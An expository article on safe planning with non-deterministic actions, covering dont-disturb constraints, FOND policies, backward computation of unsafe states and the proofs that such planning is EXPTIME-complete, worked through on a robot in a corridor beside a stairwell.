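# Safe planning when actions have uncertain outcomes: why it becomes intractable and how planners cope

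## Safety constraints and the assumption that actions are deterministic

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called a planner works out in advance what an agent should do to reach a goal. The agent can be a robot, a spacecraft or a program on a server. The planner takes a description of the starting situation, the available actions and the goal, and returns instructions for the agent. Safe planning also requires that certain situations never arise along the way. For example, a delivery robot must stay out of the stairwell, and a program that frees disk space must not erase the only copy of a document.

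A rule that forbids certain situations is fairly easy to handle when the planner can predict exactly what each action does. The planner can trace a plan from beginning to end before acting, and discard it if it passes through a forbidden situation. But many real actions have no single predictable result. Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Models*, a part of their textbook on planning, attribute this uncertainty to outside events, noisy sensing, failures, and actions that are imprecise or variable by nature. A safe planner then has to cover every possible sequence of outcomes, and the number of sequences multiplies with each further action.

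### A robot in a corridor

The basic notions are easiest to follow on a small case. A robot has to travel along a corridor beside an open stairwell. The corridor has columns 1 to 5, counted in the direction of travel, and lanes 1 to 4, counted outwards from the stairs. Lane 0 is the stairwell, and the robot must never enter it. The robot starts in column 1, lane 2, and its goal is column 5, in any lane but 0, where it stops. It has two actions:

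- "Walk" moves the robot one column forward. The robot either keeps its lane or slips one lane towards the stairs.
- "Step in" moves the robot one lane away from the stairs, within the same column, and never causes a slip. It is impossible in columns 3 and 4, which are too narrow, and in lane 4, where the robot is already against the wall.

The robot cannot stand still, so it must take one of its two actions at each step until it reaches the goal. Without slips, the problem is trivial because four walks take the robot to column 5, lane 2.

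A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, here a column and a lane. The corridor has 25 states, and the five in lane 0 are fail states, which the safety constraint forbids. Planners rarely receive such a list of states. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026), a paper on flawed planning tasks, instead uses the customary format, in which a state is the set of facts that hold at a given time. The paper calls the basic facts "fluents". An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can carry it out, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. The goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent can carry out in order from the initial state, after which the goal holds. In the slip-free corridor, walking out of column 1 has the precondition "in column 1", and its effects make "in column 2" true and "in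 column 1" false.

This format is a succinct description, in which *n* yes/no facts stand for up to 2ⁿ states. If the corridor also had thirty lamps, each on or off, the description would grow by a few dozen lines, while the number of states would grow from 25 to about 27 billion. Even an algorithm that visits each state only once can therefore take far too long on a problem with a succinct description.

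### One outcome, several outcomes, outcomes with probabilities

An action is deterministic if it has exactly one effect. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) writes this as |eff(*a*)| = 1, where eff(*a*) is the set of possible effects of action *a*. A non-deterministic action has several possible effects, and the planner does not control which one occurs, so applying the action in a state gives a set of possible next states. For example, walking from column 1, lane 2 can lead to column 2, lane 2 or to column 2, lane 1. The planner's input stays compact because it needs only one precondition and a short list of alternative effects per action, as in *FONDANT* (2026), a paper on a recent planner for such problems.

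A probabilistic action attaches a probability to each outcome. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025), for instance, works with domains of states, actions, transitions and a probability function. Probabilities let a planner prefer a plan that fails once in ten thousand runs to one that fails once in ten, whereas without them it can only establish whether failure is possible. Nau (2025), in *Acting with Nondeterministic Models*, gives two reasons for leaving probabilities out: they may be unavailable, or the planner may need a policy that works for every possible outcome. The second reason matters most for safety. It also means that whoever writes the model must choose the outcomes carefully, because a one-in-a-billion outcome counts as much as a common one, and any guarantee covers only the outcomes listed.

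Slips change the form a solution must take. Over four walks there are sixteen patterns of slipping and not slipping. The robot starts in lane 2, so two or more slips put it in the stairwell, which happens in eleven of the sixteen patterns. (The probability isn't necessarily 11/16, because the example doesn't specify how often the robot slips.) A sequence of actions can't respond to slips, since it prescribes the same next action wherever the robot is. A policy can, because it is a rule that prescribes an action for each state.

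Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, define a policy as a partial function from states to actions. It need not cover every state, and any action it assigns must be one the agent can carry out in that state. *FONDANT* defines policies more broadly, allowing the choice of action to depend on the whole history, and treats policies that depend only on the current state as a special case. The special case is enough if the only aim is to avoid fail states, because whenever a safe policy exists from a state, there is also a safe policy that ignores the history.

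A policy is useful only if the agent can tell which state it is in. Fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning assumes that the agent always sees the current state, even though the outcomes of its actions vary. For example, the robot can't predict whether it will slip on a walk, but it knows afterwards whether it did.

### What counts as intractable

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work grows with the length of the input. Work is usually measured in the worst case, as the largest number of steps (or amount of memory) an algorithm needs on any input of a given length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes polynomial growth as the accepted mark of a feasible problem and exponential growth as the traditional mark of an intractable one. The entry illustrates why length is the right measure of an input with a 60-digit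 binary numeral, which can denote a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. Sixty yes/no facts can describe about that many states.

Four classes and two adjectives are enough to place the planning problems:

- P contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in a polynomial number of steps.
- NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, such as whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula.
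- PSPACE contains the problems that some algorithm solves with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
- EXPTIME contains the problems that some algorithm solves in at most 2 to the power *p*(*n*) steps, where *n* is the input length and *p* a polynomial; chess on an *n* × *n* board is an example.
- A problem is "hard" for a class if an efficient translation turns every problem in the class into an instance of it.
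- A problem is "complete" for a class if it is hard for the class and also belongs to it.

Each class contains the classes listed before it. The "N" in NP stands for "non-deterministic", but the word has a different meaning there than in "non-deterministic actions". In complexity theory, a non-deterministic machine succeeds if at least one of its possible computations succeeds, whereas a safe policy must remain safe under every possible outcome of its actions.

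Some of these classes have not been proven to differ. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. *Intro to Theory of Computation* (Raskhodnikova, 2019), a university lecture, lists both P versus NP and P versus PSPACE as candidate open questions. But P and EXPTIME provably differ. Planning from a succinct description is PSPACE-complete with deterministic actions and EXPTIME-complete with observable non-deterministic ones. A proof that P equals PSPACE, which almost nobody expects, would therefore make deterministic planning tractable but leave non-deterministic planning as intractable as before.

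### Avoiding harm when effects are predictable

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, showed how much a planner can do with a safety constraint when actions are deterministic. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In their running example, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that have no backup.

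They wanted a remedy that was computationally practical. Giving the agent a utility function, which ranks outcomes by value, tends to turn the search for an acceptable plan into a search for the best one, and in the worst case that means examining every plan. They judged that it would also be intractable for the agent to prove, in a general logic of time, that each action is harmless before taking it. So they restricted the form of the prohibition.

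The result is a constraint written dont-disturb(*C*), where *C* is a logical sentence whose variables, if any, range over all objects. In the disk example, *C* is "*f* is on tape or *f* is a file on disk", so the agent may remove a file from the disk only if a tape copy exists. Let *W*₀ be the description of the world before a sequence of actions and *W*ⱼ the description after the *j*-th action. The sequence satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if every instance of *C* (that is, *C* with its variables filled in) that is true in *W*₀ is also true in every *W*ⱼ.

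The "if" clause makes the agent responsible only for violations it adds. Suppose *C* is the condition that all of a user's files are closed to other readers, and one is already open at the start. The agent doesn't have to close that file, but it must not open any of the others. The clause also makes any set of dont-disturb constraints consistent, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. For ordinary behavioural constraints, which require a condition to be true over some stretch of time, consistency is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine it correctly for every set.

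These constraints override the user's goal. If the only way to free the disk space is to destroy a file without a backup, the agent should decline the task. Weld and Etzioni also define a milder constraint, restore(*C*), for conditions that the agent may violate temporarily but should restore by the end. For example, an agent that decompresses files to search them should recompress them afterward. The user's goal takes precedence over restore constraints.

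Enforcing dont-disturb takes one extra test during planning. Their planner builds a plan by adding actions that achieve open subgoals. Before it adds an action, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint and computes the condition under which the effect would break the constraint. If the effect makes *P* false and the constraint protects "*P* or *Q*", the condition is "*Q* is false". If the computed condition is "never", the planner adds the action. Otherwise it has four possible repairs:

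- Disavow: the effect already holds in the initial state, so the action does no new damage and the planner can add it.
- Confront: the effect occurs only under some circumstance *S*, and the planner adds a subgoal that makes *S* false when the agent acts.
- Evade: the planner adds steps which ensure that the condition for a violation is false after the action.
- Refuse: the planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the subgoal.

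For a command that deletes the file paper.tex, the test returns the condition "paper.tex is not on tape". Disavowing fails because the file exists at the start, and confronting fails because the command always deletes it. The remaining options are evasion, by archiving the file to tape first, and refusal.

The test is fast, as each comparison takes time proportional to *e* × *c*, where *e* is the number of elementary facts in the action's effects and *c* the number in the constraint, once the constraint is in a standard logical form. The repairs take little more time. Refusing takes constant time, disavowing takes time linear in the size of the initial state, and confronting takes time linear in the size of *S*. Evading takes as long as reasoning backwards through the one action.

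It is harder to estimate how many plans the planner has to try before it finds a safe one, and Weld and Etzioni do not claim a bound. Refusals narrow the search, which may speed it up, but they can also push the planner into a much deeper search for a safe plan, or one that never halts. Weld and Etzioni conclude that safe planning "can be formulated as a standard planning problem." This is weaker than saying that safe planning is easy, since standard planning is already PSPACE-complete. Their conclusion seems right, and the disk example shows why. The planner can calculate what deletion does, so it could write the prohibition into the action as an extra precondition, "the file is on tape", and pass the result to an ordinary planner with no special handling of safety.

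### An effect that may or may not happen

All of this depends on Weld and Etzioni's explicit assumption that actions have "effects which are deterministic and completely predictable". They also assume that the agent knows the initial state completely and is the sole cause of change. Their closing questions ask how to weaken the assumptions of a static world and complete information, but don't mention predictable effects. Dropping the static-world assumption would account for some uncertain effects, because a planner can model an outside event that interferes with an action as another possible outcome of that action. But a wheel can slip or a tape drive can jam even when nothing else in the world changes.

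The definition of dont-disturb is the first thing to fail when actions have uncertain outcomes, because it assumes a single world after the *j*-th action. With two possible outcomes per action, there can be up to 2ʲ different worlds at that point.

The test on added actions also gives wrong results when an action can fail. Suppose, in the disk example, that archiving sometimes fails because the tape jams. The planner evades the threat as before, by archiving paper.tex and then deleting it. If its model contains only the successful outcome, the plan passes the test, but the agent destroys the only copy if the tape jams. A cautious modeller might instead give archiving no effect. Evasion then never succeeds, and the planner refuses every deletion, even though a safe procedure exists. The agent could archive the file, check whether the copy is on the tape, delete the original only if it is,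 and otherwise try again. No fixed sequence of actions can express this procedure, because it needs a branch that depends on whether archiving worked.

Confrontation works by making the circumstance *S* false, so it cannot prevent an effect that occurs by chance, because the model contains no *S* for that effect. Refusal remains sound as long as the planner tests every possible effect, but it rules out actions that a policy could use safely.

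In the corridor, a fixed sequence of actions can fail however the deterministic model is adjusted. Let the constraint be that the robot is not in lane 0. If the planner's model leaves out slips, a walk never changes the lane, so the test finds no conflict and the planner returns the four walks that fail under eleven slip patterns. If the planner instead assumes a slip on every walk, it can find a plan that passes every test: walk once, step in three times, walk three times. Under that assumption, the robot drops to lane 1 in column 2, climbs to lane 4, and arrives in column 5 in lane 1. But the plan fails if the first walk goes better than assumed. Without a slip, the robot is in lane 2 of column 2, reaches the wall after two steps in, and cannot take the third.

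No better list exists. Two inward steps take a robot that has not slipped from lane 2 to the wall, so a list that the robot can always carry out contains at most two of them before column 3. If the robot slips on its first walk, it therefore leaves column 2 in lane 3 at best. It has three walks left and cannot step inward in columns 3 and 4, so if it slips on all three, it ends in lane 0.

A policy can succeed here even though every fixed sequence of actions fails. In column 1 the robot walks. In column 2 it steps in until it reaches lane 4, which takes two steps if it has not slipped and three if it has. It then walks to the end, and even if it slips three times on the way, it is still in lane 1. It always arrives within seven actions. This makes the policy a strong policy, meaning one that reaches the goal within a bounded number of steps under every outcome.

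No such bound would exist if a walk could also leave the robot where it was, because the wheels might spin any number of times in a row. The same rule would then be a strong cyclic policy, which may repeat attempts but reaches the goal if every possible outcome of a repeated action eventually occurs. This condition is usually called fairness. Schmalz and Jain define it to mean that if the agent applies an action infinitely often in a state, each of the action's possible effects occurs infinitely often. Fairness helps the agent reach goals but doesn't help it avoid fail states, since a single bad outcome is enough to end in one.

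The policy also depends on climbing early. Suppose the robot has reached column 3 in lane 2. It is not in the stairwell, and its next walk cannot put it there, so that action passes when checked alone against the constraint. But two slips in a row would take the robot to lane 0, and walking is the only action it has left. Schmalz and Jain call such a state unsafe because no policy can guarantee that the agent avoids the fail states from there. A state is safe if some policy can guarantee this. The unsafe region is the set of all unsafe states, including the fail states. In the corridor, this region is larger than the stairwell, and a planner has to find its edge before it can tell which walks to allow.

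## How to compute which states are safe

A planner can find the unsafe region by treating the problem as a game against an opponent. In each state, the planner picks an action, and then the opponent picks one of the action's possible outcomes. The planner sees the outcome before it picks again. The opponent wins if the agent ever enters a fail state; otherwise, the planner wins.

The opponent is imaginary, and the robot may slip only rarely, but a policy that wins however the opponent plays is safe under every outcome. *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, a section of Steven LaValle's textbook *Planning Algorithms*, presents planning against such an opponent as reasonable when the planner has no information about which outcome to expect.

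Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023) survey the large literature on such games in their book *Games on Graphs*. The players move a token along the edges of a graph, and each position belongs to the player who moves from it. In a planning problem, the states belong to the planner, and each pair of a state and an action belongs to the opponent. For example, "walk from column 2, lane 3" is a position from which the opponent has two moves. The opponent plays a reachability game, trying to bring the token to certain positions, while the planner plays a safety game, trying to keep it away from them. These are two views of the same game, and Giannetti (2024), in a paper also titled *Games on Graphs*, uses this duality to solve both kinds with a single algorithm.

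### The value of a state

Each state *s* has a value V(*s*), which is 1 if the opponent can force a failure from *s* and 0 if the planner can prevent it. Fail states have value 1. For every other state, Schmalz and Jain compute the value with this rule:

V(*s*) = min over actions *a* of ( max over outcomes *s′* of V(*s′*) )

Here *a* ranges over the actions available in *s*, and *s′* ranges over the states to which *a* can lead. The inner maximum is the opponent's choice, and it equals 1 if any outcome of the action has value 1, even if the others are harmless. The outer minimum is the planner's choice, and it equals 0 if at least one action has no outcome of value 1.

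From column 2, lane 3, walking leads to lane 3 or lane 2 of column 3. Lane 3 has value 0 there and lane 2 has value 1, so the maximum for walking is 1. Stepping in leads only to column 2, lane 4, which has value 0. The minimum of 1 and 0 is 0, so column 2, lane 3 is safe, but only because the robot can step in.

Over several steps, the rule alternates between the players, taking a minimum over the first action, a maximum over its outcomes, a minimum over the second action, and so on. *Nondeterministic case*, another section of LaValle's textbook, uses the same alternation to find plans with the lowest worst-case cost. The order matters because the planner can fit each action to the outcomes that came before it. If it had to commit to a fixed list of actions before seeing any outcome, all the minimums would come before all the maximums. From column 1, lane 2, the alternating order gives 0,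 while the best fixed list that the robot can always carry out gives 1.

The rule alone does not always determine the values. Suppose the only action in some harmless state leaves the agent where it is. The rule then reduces to V(*s*) = V(*s*), which is true for both 0 and 1. The correct value is 0, because an agent that stays there forever never fails. A planner gets the right answer by starting every state except the fail states at 0 and raising a value to 1 only when the rule requires it.

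### Backward propagation

The planner could apply the rule to all states again and again until no value changes. It is faster to start from the fail states and work backwards:

1. Mark every fail state.
2. Take a marked state that has not had its turn yet, find every action that can lead to it from any state, and label those actions bad.
3. If all the actions of some state are now bad, mark that state too.
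4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every marked state has had its turn.

The marked states are then the unsafe region. Schmalz and Jain adapt their version of this algorithm, Prop-U, from a known algorithm for reachability games. Prop-U requires every state to have at least one action, so a state where the agent may stop, such as the goal, needs an extra action that leaves the agent in place.

In the corridor, the algorithm first marks the five stairwell states. A walk from lane 1 can slip into the stairwell, so walks from lane 1 in columns 1 to 4 are bad. In columns 1 and 2, the robot can step in instead of walking, so those states stay unmarked. In columns 3 and 4 it can only walk, so the algorithm marks lane 1 of both columns.

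Walking from column 3, lane 2 can now end in a marked state, column 4, lane 1. The robot has no other action in column 3, lane 2, so the algorithm marks that state too. Walking from lane 1, 2 or 3 of column 2 is now bad, because it can end in lane 1 or lane 2 of column 3. But the robot can step in from all three lanes, so the algorithm marks none of them and stops. The unsafe region consists of the stairwell and three states beside it, eight states in total.

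The actions that are not bad are the ones the robot may safely take:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane 4 | walk | walk | walk | walk | stop |
| Lane 3 | walk or step in | step in | walk | walk | stop |
| Lane 2 | walk or step in | step in | unsafe | walk | stop |
| Lane 1 | step in | step in | unsafe | unsafe | stop |
| Lane 0 | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |

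The robot must therefore be in lane 4 before it walks out of column 2. A policy needs one permitted action for each state the robot might enter. The policy introduced earlier meets this condition from column 1, lane 2. The robot walks, steps in until it reaches lane 4, then walks to the end. This policy covers 14 of the 17 safe states. The robot never visits the other three, which are in column 1, because its first action takes it out of that column.

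### Why the marks are correct

The proof has two halves, one for each player. Bertrand and colleagues base it on a state's rank, as does Giannetti. The rank is the round in which the state gets its mark. Fail states have rank 0. A state has rank 1 if each of its actions can lead straight to a fail state. Column 4, lane 1 and column 3, lane 1 have rank 1, and column 3, lane 2 has rank 2.

Every marked state is unsafe. In a marked state of rank 1 or more, every action has at least one outcome with a lower rank, since otherwise the state would not have been marked in that round. The opponent picks that outcome each time, so the rank falls with every step and the planner reaches a fail state, which has rank 0, after finitely many steps. From column 3, lane 2, this takes two slips.

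When the algorithm stops, every unmarked state is safe. Each unmarked state has at least one action whose outcomes are all unmarked. A policy that always picks such an action keeps the agent in unmarked states forever. Every fail state is marked, so the agent never enters one.

The second half also gives the planner a safe policy. Each action depends only on the current state, so staying safe never requires a record of the history. The same policy works from every safe state, so the planner doesn't have to recompute it if the agent starts in a different one.

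### Why it takes linear time

The algorithm marks each state at most once and gives it one turn in step 2. During that turn it looks at the transitions that lead into the state, where a transition is one possible outcome of one action in one state. It therefore looks at each transition at most once. To avoid rechecking all of a state's actions in step 3, it can count the actions that are not yet bad, lower the count each time one becomes bad, and mark the state when the count reaches zero. It also needs an index of transitions by the state they lead to. Giannetti builds one by storing a second copy of the graph with every edge reversed.

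If there are *m* pairs of a state and an available action, and no action has more than *b* outcomes, there are at most *b* × *m* transitions, which Schmalz and Jain give as the worst-case running time. The work can be much less when few transitions lead to unsafe states. *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) bounds the work for the same computation by the number of edges that end in the marked set. The corridor has 42 transitions, including the four that keep the robot in place at the goal but excluding moves from the stairwell. The algorithm processes only the ten that lead to unsafe states.

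*Conditional planning*, a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Freiburg, describes a simpler method that rechecks every remaining state in each round. The method starts with all the states that satisfy the safety condition and repeatedly removes those with no action guaranteed to keep the agent in the set. After *i* rounds, the states left are those from which the agent can stay safe for at least *i* more steps. In the chapter's example, an animal drinks at a river, eats at a pasture and must cross a desert between them. Its hunger and thirst grow with every time step, and it dies if either reaches level 3. Two rounds are enough, and the remaining plan is to go back and forth between river and pasture forever. This method finds the same states as marking, but the work can grow with the number of rounds times the number of transitions.

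### Weak, strong and strong cyclic policies

The animal has no destination and only needs to stay safe, but the robot also has to reach its goal. In the corridor, any safe policy gets it there, because every action moves it forward or inward and the corridor is finite. In other problems, an agent can stay safe by going in circles or doing nothing, so the planner has to require progress towards the goal separately.

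*Weak, strong, and strong cyclic planning via symbolic model checking* (2003) also defines weak policies, which meet a lower standard than strong and strong cyclic ones. A policy is weak if at least one possible run reaches the goal. "Always walk" is a weak policy from column 1, lane 2, because the robot reaches the goal if it slips at most once.

The same paper defines a strong cyclic policy as one that never leads to a state from which it can no longer reach the goal. *Conditional planning* gives the example of tossing a die until it shows a six. This problem has a strong cyclic policy but no strong one, because no number of tosses is certain to produce a six.

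Marking also finds the states from which a strong policy exists, but it starts at the goal. As *FONDANT* describes, the planner adds a state if some action there has all its outcomes already in the set, and repeats this until the set stops growing. For a weak policy, one outcome in the set is enough. If the agent can only go in circles from a state, the planner never adds that state to the strong set. In the avoidance problem, the planner never marks such a state, so it counts as safe.

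To find strong cyclic policies, the procedure in *Conditional planning* starts with a set of candidate states and grows a second set backwards from the goal, using only actions that are sure to lead to candidate states. It then removes the candidates that aren't in the second set and repeats the process with the rest. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states, but not linear, because it has to search from the goal again after each removal.

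A planner can combine a goal with a safety constraint by treating fail states as dead ends. Any strong or strong cyclic policy must then avoid them, because the goal cannot be reached from a dead end.

### What fairness adds

A strong cyclic policy is defined as one that keeps the goal within reach. Concluding that the agent gets there requires the fairness assumption. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) proves that a policy is strong cyclic exactly when all its fair runs reach the goal. Suppose a fair run of a strong cyclic policy went on forever without reaching the goal. Because there are finitely many states, the run would visit some of them infinitely often. By fairness, it would also visit all their possible successors infinitely often, then the successors of those, and so on. The policy keeps the goal within reach from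 each of these states, so the run would eventually reach it, which is a contradiction. Conversely, if a policy can lead to a state with no path to the goal, some fair run enters that state and never reaches the goal.

*Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) describes a probabilistic reading of fairness, in which every outcome has a non-zero probability, which may be unknown. The paper finds this reading interchangeable with the language-theoretic one when the task is to reach a goal. Under the probabilistic reading, a strong cyclic policy succeeds with probability 1.

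Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on why attempts fail. Wheels that spin on a wet patch will probably grip eventually, but a robot with a broken motor won't move however often it tries. A model that only lists "no movement" as a possible outcome of walking doesn't distinguish the two cases. Rodriguez and colleagues built a planner that lets the modeller specify which actions are fair and under what conditions, so that a policy relies on repeating an action only where that is likely to work.

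When the planner only has to avoid unsafe states, it can ignore whether outcomes are fair, because fairness restricts only infinite runs and any win for the opponent in the marking game takes finitely many steps.

### Turning avoidance into goal-reaching

Schmalz and Jain also show how to rewrite a pure avoidance problem as a goal-reaching one. The construction adds an artificial goal state, *g*, and makes two changes:

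- Every action in a state that is not a fail state gets *g* as an additional possible outcome.
- Every action in a fail state leads back to that fail state, so the agent can never leave.

The new problem has a strong cyclic policy exactly when the original has a safe one. A safe policy never enters a fail state, so *g* is a possible outcome at every step. On an infinite run, the agent would take some action in the same state infinitely often, and by fairness that action would eventually lead to *g*. Conversely, a policy that always reaches *g* cannot enter a fail state, because the agent would be stuck there, so the same policy avoids the fail states in the original problem.

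The translation requires fairness, although avoidance itself does not. Without fairness, the opponent could go forever without picking *g*, and even a safe policy would count as a failure. The artificial goal, which doesn't represent any real event, forces the policy to stay safe for as long as the run lasts, because any number of steps might pass before *g* occurs.

The translation adds one outcome per action, so the problem grows very little. In the corridor's succinct description, every action would gain the new fact "finished" as an alternative effect and "not in lane 0" as an extra precondition. The robot would then have no available actions in the stairwell states, which traps it just as well. Avoiding fail states is thus a special case of reaching goals under uncertain outcomes, and a general FOND planner can solve it without treating safety separately. This extends Weld and Etzioni's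 conclusion about safe planning to non-deterministic actions, at least for constraints that forbid a set of states.

### Linear in the number of transitions

Backward propagation takes time linear in the length of a list of all the states and transitions, but that list can be exponentially longer than a succinct description of the problem. If the corridor has thirty lamps, the stairwell alone accounts for more than five billion states. The algorithm marks them all in its first step, even though the lamps don't affect where the robot can safely walk. Backward propagation ran out of memory on Schmalz and Jain's benchmarks. Many planners instead search forward from the initial state to avoid listing the whole unsafe region.

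A planner can list all the states and run the algorithm on them, so deciding whether a state is safe takes at most exponential time in the length of the problem's description.

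## Why the worst case grows from polynomial space to exponential time

Backward propagation lists every state, but when actions are deterministic, a planner can avoid this and use only a polynomial amount of memory. Every algorithm for non-deterministic actions needs exponential time in the worst case, even if the agent has no goal and only has to avoid fail states.

### Plans, histories and policies

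A plan of twenty deterministic actions has one history, which is the sequence of states the agent passes through. If each action has two possible outcomes, the plan has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 histories, and each additional action doubles that number.

Many histories can end in the same state. In the corridor, the last three walks allow eight patterns of slipping but lead to only four states, because only the number of slips affects the robot's lane. In a longer and wider corridor, twenty walks would lead to at most 21 states. The planner can treat histories that end in the same state alike if that state contains everything that matters for the future, a condition that Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) call the Markov assumption in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*. Backward propagation relies on this assumption to handle each state only once, however many histories lead there.

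Different histories lead to different states when the state records every outcome. Suppose a corridor has twenty unreliable lamps, and each time the robot walks, it either switches on the next lamp or leaves it off. After twenty walks, every possible history has produced a different state. If the robot must then set twenty switches to match the lamps, a policy written as a table needs over a million entries, although the problem's description contains only a few dozen facts.

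A large table does not by itself make a problem hard. Here, the rule "flip a switch that doesn't match its lamp" replaces every entry. Deterministic plans can be exponentially long too. If *n* switches form a binary counter that the agent can only advance by one, going from all off to all on takes 2ⁿ − 1 actions. A hardness proof has to show that no shortcut works for every problem, usually by showing that planning problems can encode arbitrary computations of a certain kind.

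### Why deterministic planning fits in polynomial space

Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that planning with deterministic actions and one known initial state is PSPACE-complete. The problem is in PSPACE because a planner can use polynomial memory to find out whether a plan exists, without storing the plan itself. A plan with 2ⁿ − 1 actions wouldn't fit in that memory.

To test whether state *t* is reachable from state *s* in at most 2ⁱ steps, the planner tries every state as a possible midpoint. For each one, it tests whether the midpoint is reachable from *s* in half the steps, then reuses the same memory to test whether *t* is reachable from the midpoint in the other half. It splits each of these tests the same way. No plan has to visit a state twice, so *n* levels of splitting are enough. Each level stores only a few *n*-bit states, so the memory grows roughly with *n*². Walter Savitch introduced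 this method in 1970. It saves memory but can take around 2 to the power *n*² computing steps, far more than listing the states would take.

The hardness half of Bylander's proof uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells with one symbol each, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and an internal state. Fixed rules determine what the head writes, where it moves and which state comes next. A configuration consists of the tape contents, head position and state.

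If the machine uses only polynomially many cells, a short list of yes/no facts can describe its configuration. Each rule becomes a small group of actions, one for each head position, and the goal is an accepting internal state. A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. A polynomial-time planner would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time.

### Choices as "exists", outcomes as "for all"

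Michael Littman proved in 1997 that planning with non-deterministic actions and full observation is EXPTIME-complete, by a translation from a two-player game. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, gives a more direct proof based on alternating Turing machines. Such a machine may have several rules for the same situation, and each of its internal states carries one of four labels: "exists", "for all", "accept" or "reject". The labels determine which configurations are accepting:

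- A configuration labelled "accept" is accepting, and one labelled "reject" is not.
- An "exists" configuration is accepting if at least one of its successors is.
- A "for all" configuration is accepting if all of its successors are.

The machine accepts an input if the initial configuration is accepting. This has the same structure as the planner's game against an imaginary opponent, and Rintanen's translation makes the match exact. As before, the facts describe the configuration. For an "exists" step with *k* possible successors, the planner chooses one of *k* deterministic actions, and for a "for all" step, it has a single action with *k* outcomes. The policy then branches on the outcome and continues from the resulting configuration. The machine accepts exactly when some policy reaches an accepting configuration under every outcome.

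This proves EXPTIME-hardness because alternating machines with polynomial memory solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME, a theorem Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer published in 1981. These machines can't solve more because each has at most exponentially many configurations, so an ordinary algorithm can list them all and work backwards from the accepting ones in exponential time.

The other direction explains how so little memory can be enough to simulate such a long computation. The run of an ordinary machine that takes exponentially many steps can be written as a table with a row for each step and a column for each tape cell. Each entry records the symbol in that cell and, if the head is there, the machine's internal state. The table is too large to store, but each entry depends on only three entries in the row above, those for the same cell and its two neighbours.

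The alternating machine starts with the claim that a certain entry in the last row is accepting. In an "exists" step, it guesses the contents of three entries in the row above that would account for the claim. In a "for all" step, it chooses one of those three guesses as the next claim. It repeats these steps until it reaches the first row, where it can check the claim against the input. If a claim is false, at least one of the three claims supporting it must also be false, so some sequence of "for all" choices leads to a false claim about the first row. The machine stores only one claim at a time, along with its row and column numbers in binary.

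A planning problem can encode the same procedure. The planner makes claims through its actions, and the outcomes determine which claim is checked next. Since any claim may be checked, a policy succeeds under every outcome only if its claims agree with the entire exponentially long computation.

The argument needs a change to cover strong cyclic policies, because they may contain loops and still count as solutions, while an alternating machine that runs forever doesn't accept. Rintanen excludes loops with a step counter. If the problem has *n* facts, *n* + 1 extra facts hold a binary number that every action increases by one. The goal also requires that the highest digit is still 0, which means that the agent has taken fewer than 2ⁿ actions. Any problem that had a strong policy still has one, since the planner can always choose a policy that never visits a state twice.

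The upper bound comes from listing all the states, as for avoidance. Finding a strong cyclic policy takes polynomial instead of linear time in the number of states, but the total is still exponential, since the cube of 2ⁿ, for example, is 2³ⁿ. Together with the hardness proof, this bound makes the problem EXPTIME-complete.

Savitch's method splits a plan at its midpoint, which works for a deterministic plan because the agent is in one particular state there. It doesn't help here because an agent halfway through a policy may be in any of exponentially many states, depending on the outcomes so far, and the planner can't store them all in polynomial memory.

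The result also implies that some solvable problems most likely have no policy with a short description like the rule for the lamps. If every solvable problem had one, a planner could try every short description and check each in polynomial space, because a fixed policy leaves no choices open. EXPTIME would then equal PSPACE, which few complexity theorists expect.

### Forbidding states does not raise the class

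Rewriting avoidance as goal-reaching showed that it is no harder than finding a strong cyclic policy. It is no easier either. The same simulation proves this once the goal is gone and the problem has these fail states and actions instead:

- Every configuration labelled "reject" is a fail state, and so is every state in which the step counter has reached 2ⁿ.
- In a configuration labelled "accept", the agent's only action leaves everything as it is, including the counter.

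Suppose the machine accepts. At each "exists" step, the planner can choose a successor that is closer to acceptance, so no configuration repeats. The agent reaches an accepting configuration before the counter runs out, and it can stay there safely forever.

Now suppose a safe policy exists. Every action outside the accepting configurations advances the counter, so an agent that never reaches an accepting configuration eventually fails. Because the policy never fails, it must reach an accepting configuration under every outcome, so the machine accepts. Avoiding fail states is therefore also EXPTIME-complete.

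The counter lets a deadline be written as a rule about which states to avoid. In the corridor, reaching column 5 within seven actions is the same as never being short of column 5 after seven actions. Dropping the goal and planning only to stay safe therefore doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case.

With deterministic actions, a prohibition does not raise the worst-case complexity. Let *F* be a formula that describes the fail states. If the planner adds "not *F*" to the goal and to the precondition of every action, the agent is stuck as soon as it enters a fail state, so no valid plan passes through one. Rintanen's format allows any logical formula as a precondition, and the description grows by only one copy of *F* per action. The result is an ordinary deterministic problem, still in PSPACE. Staying safe forever, which requires finding a safe path that ends in a safe loop, is also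 in PSPACE.

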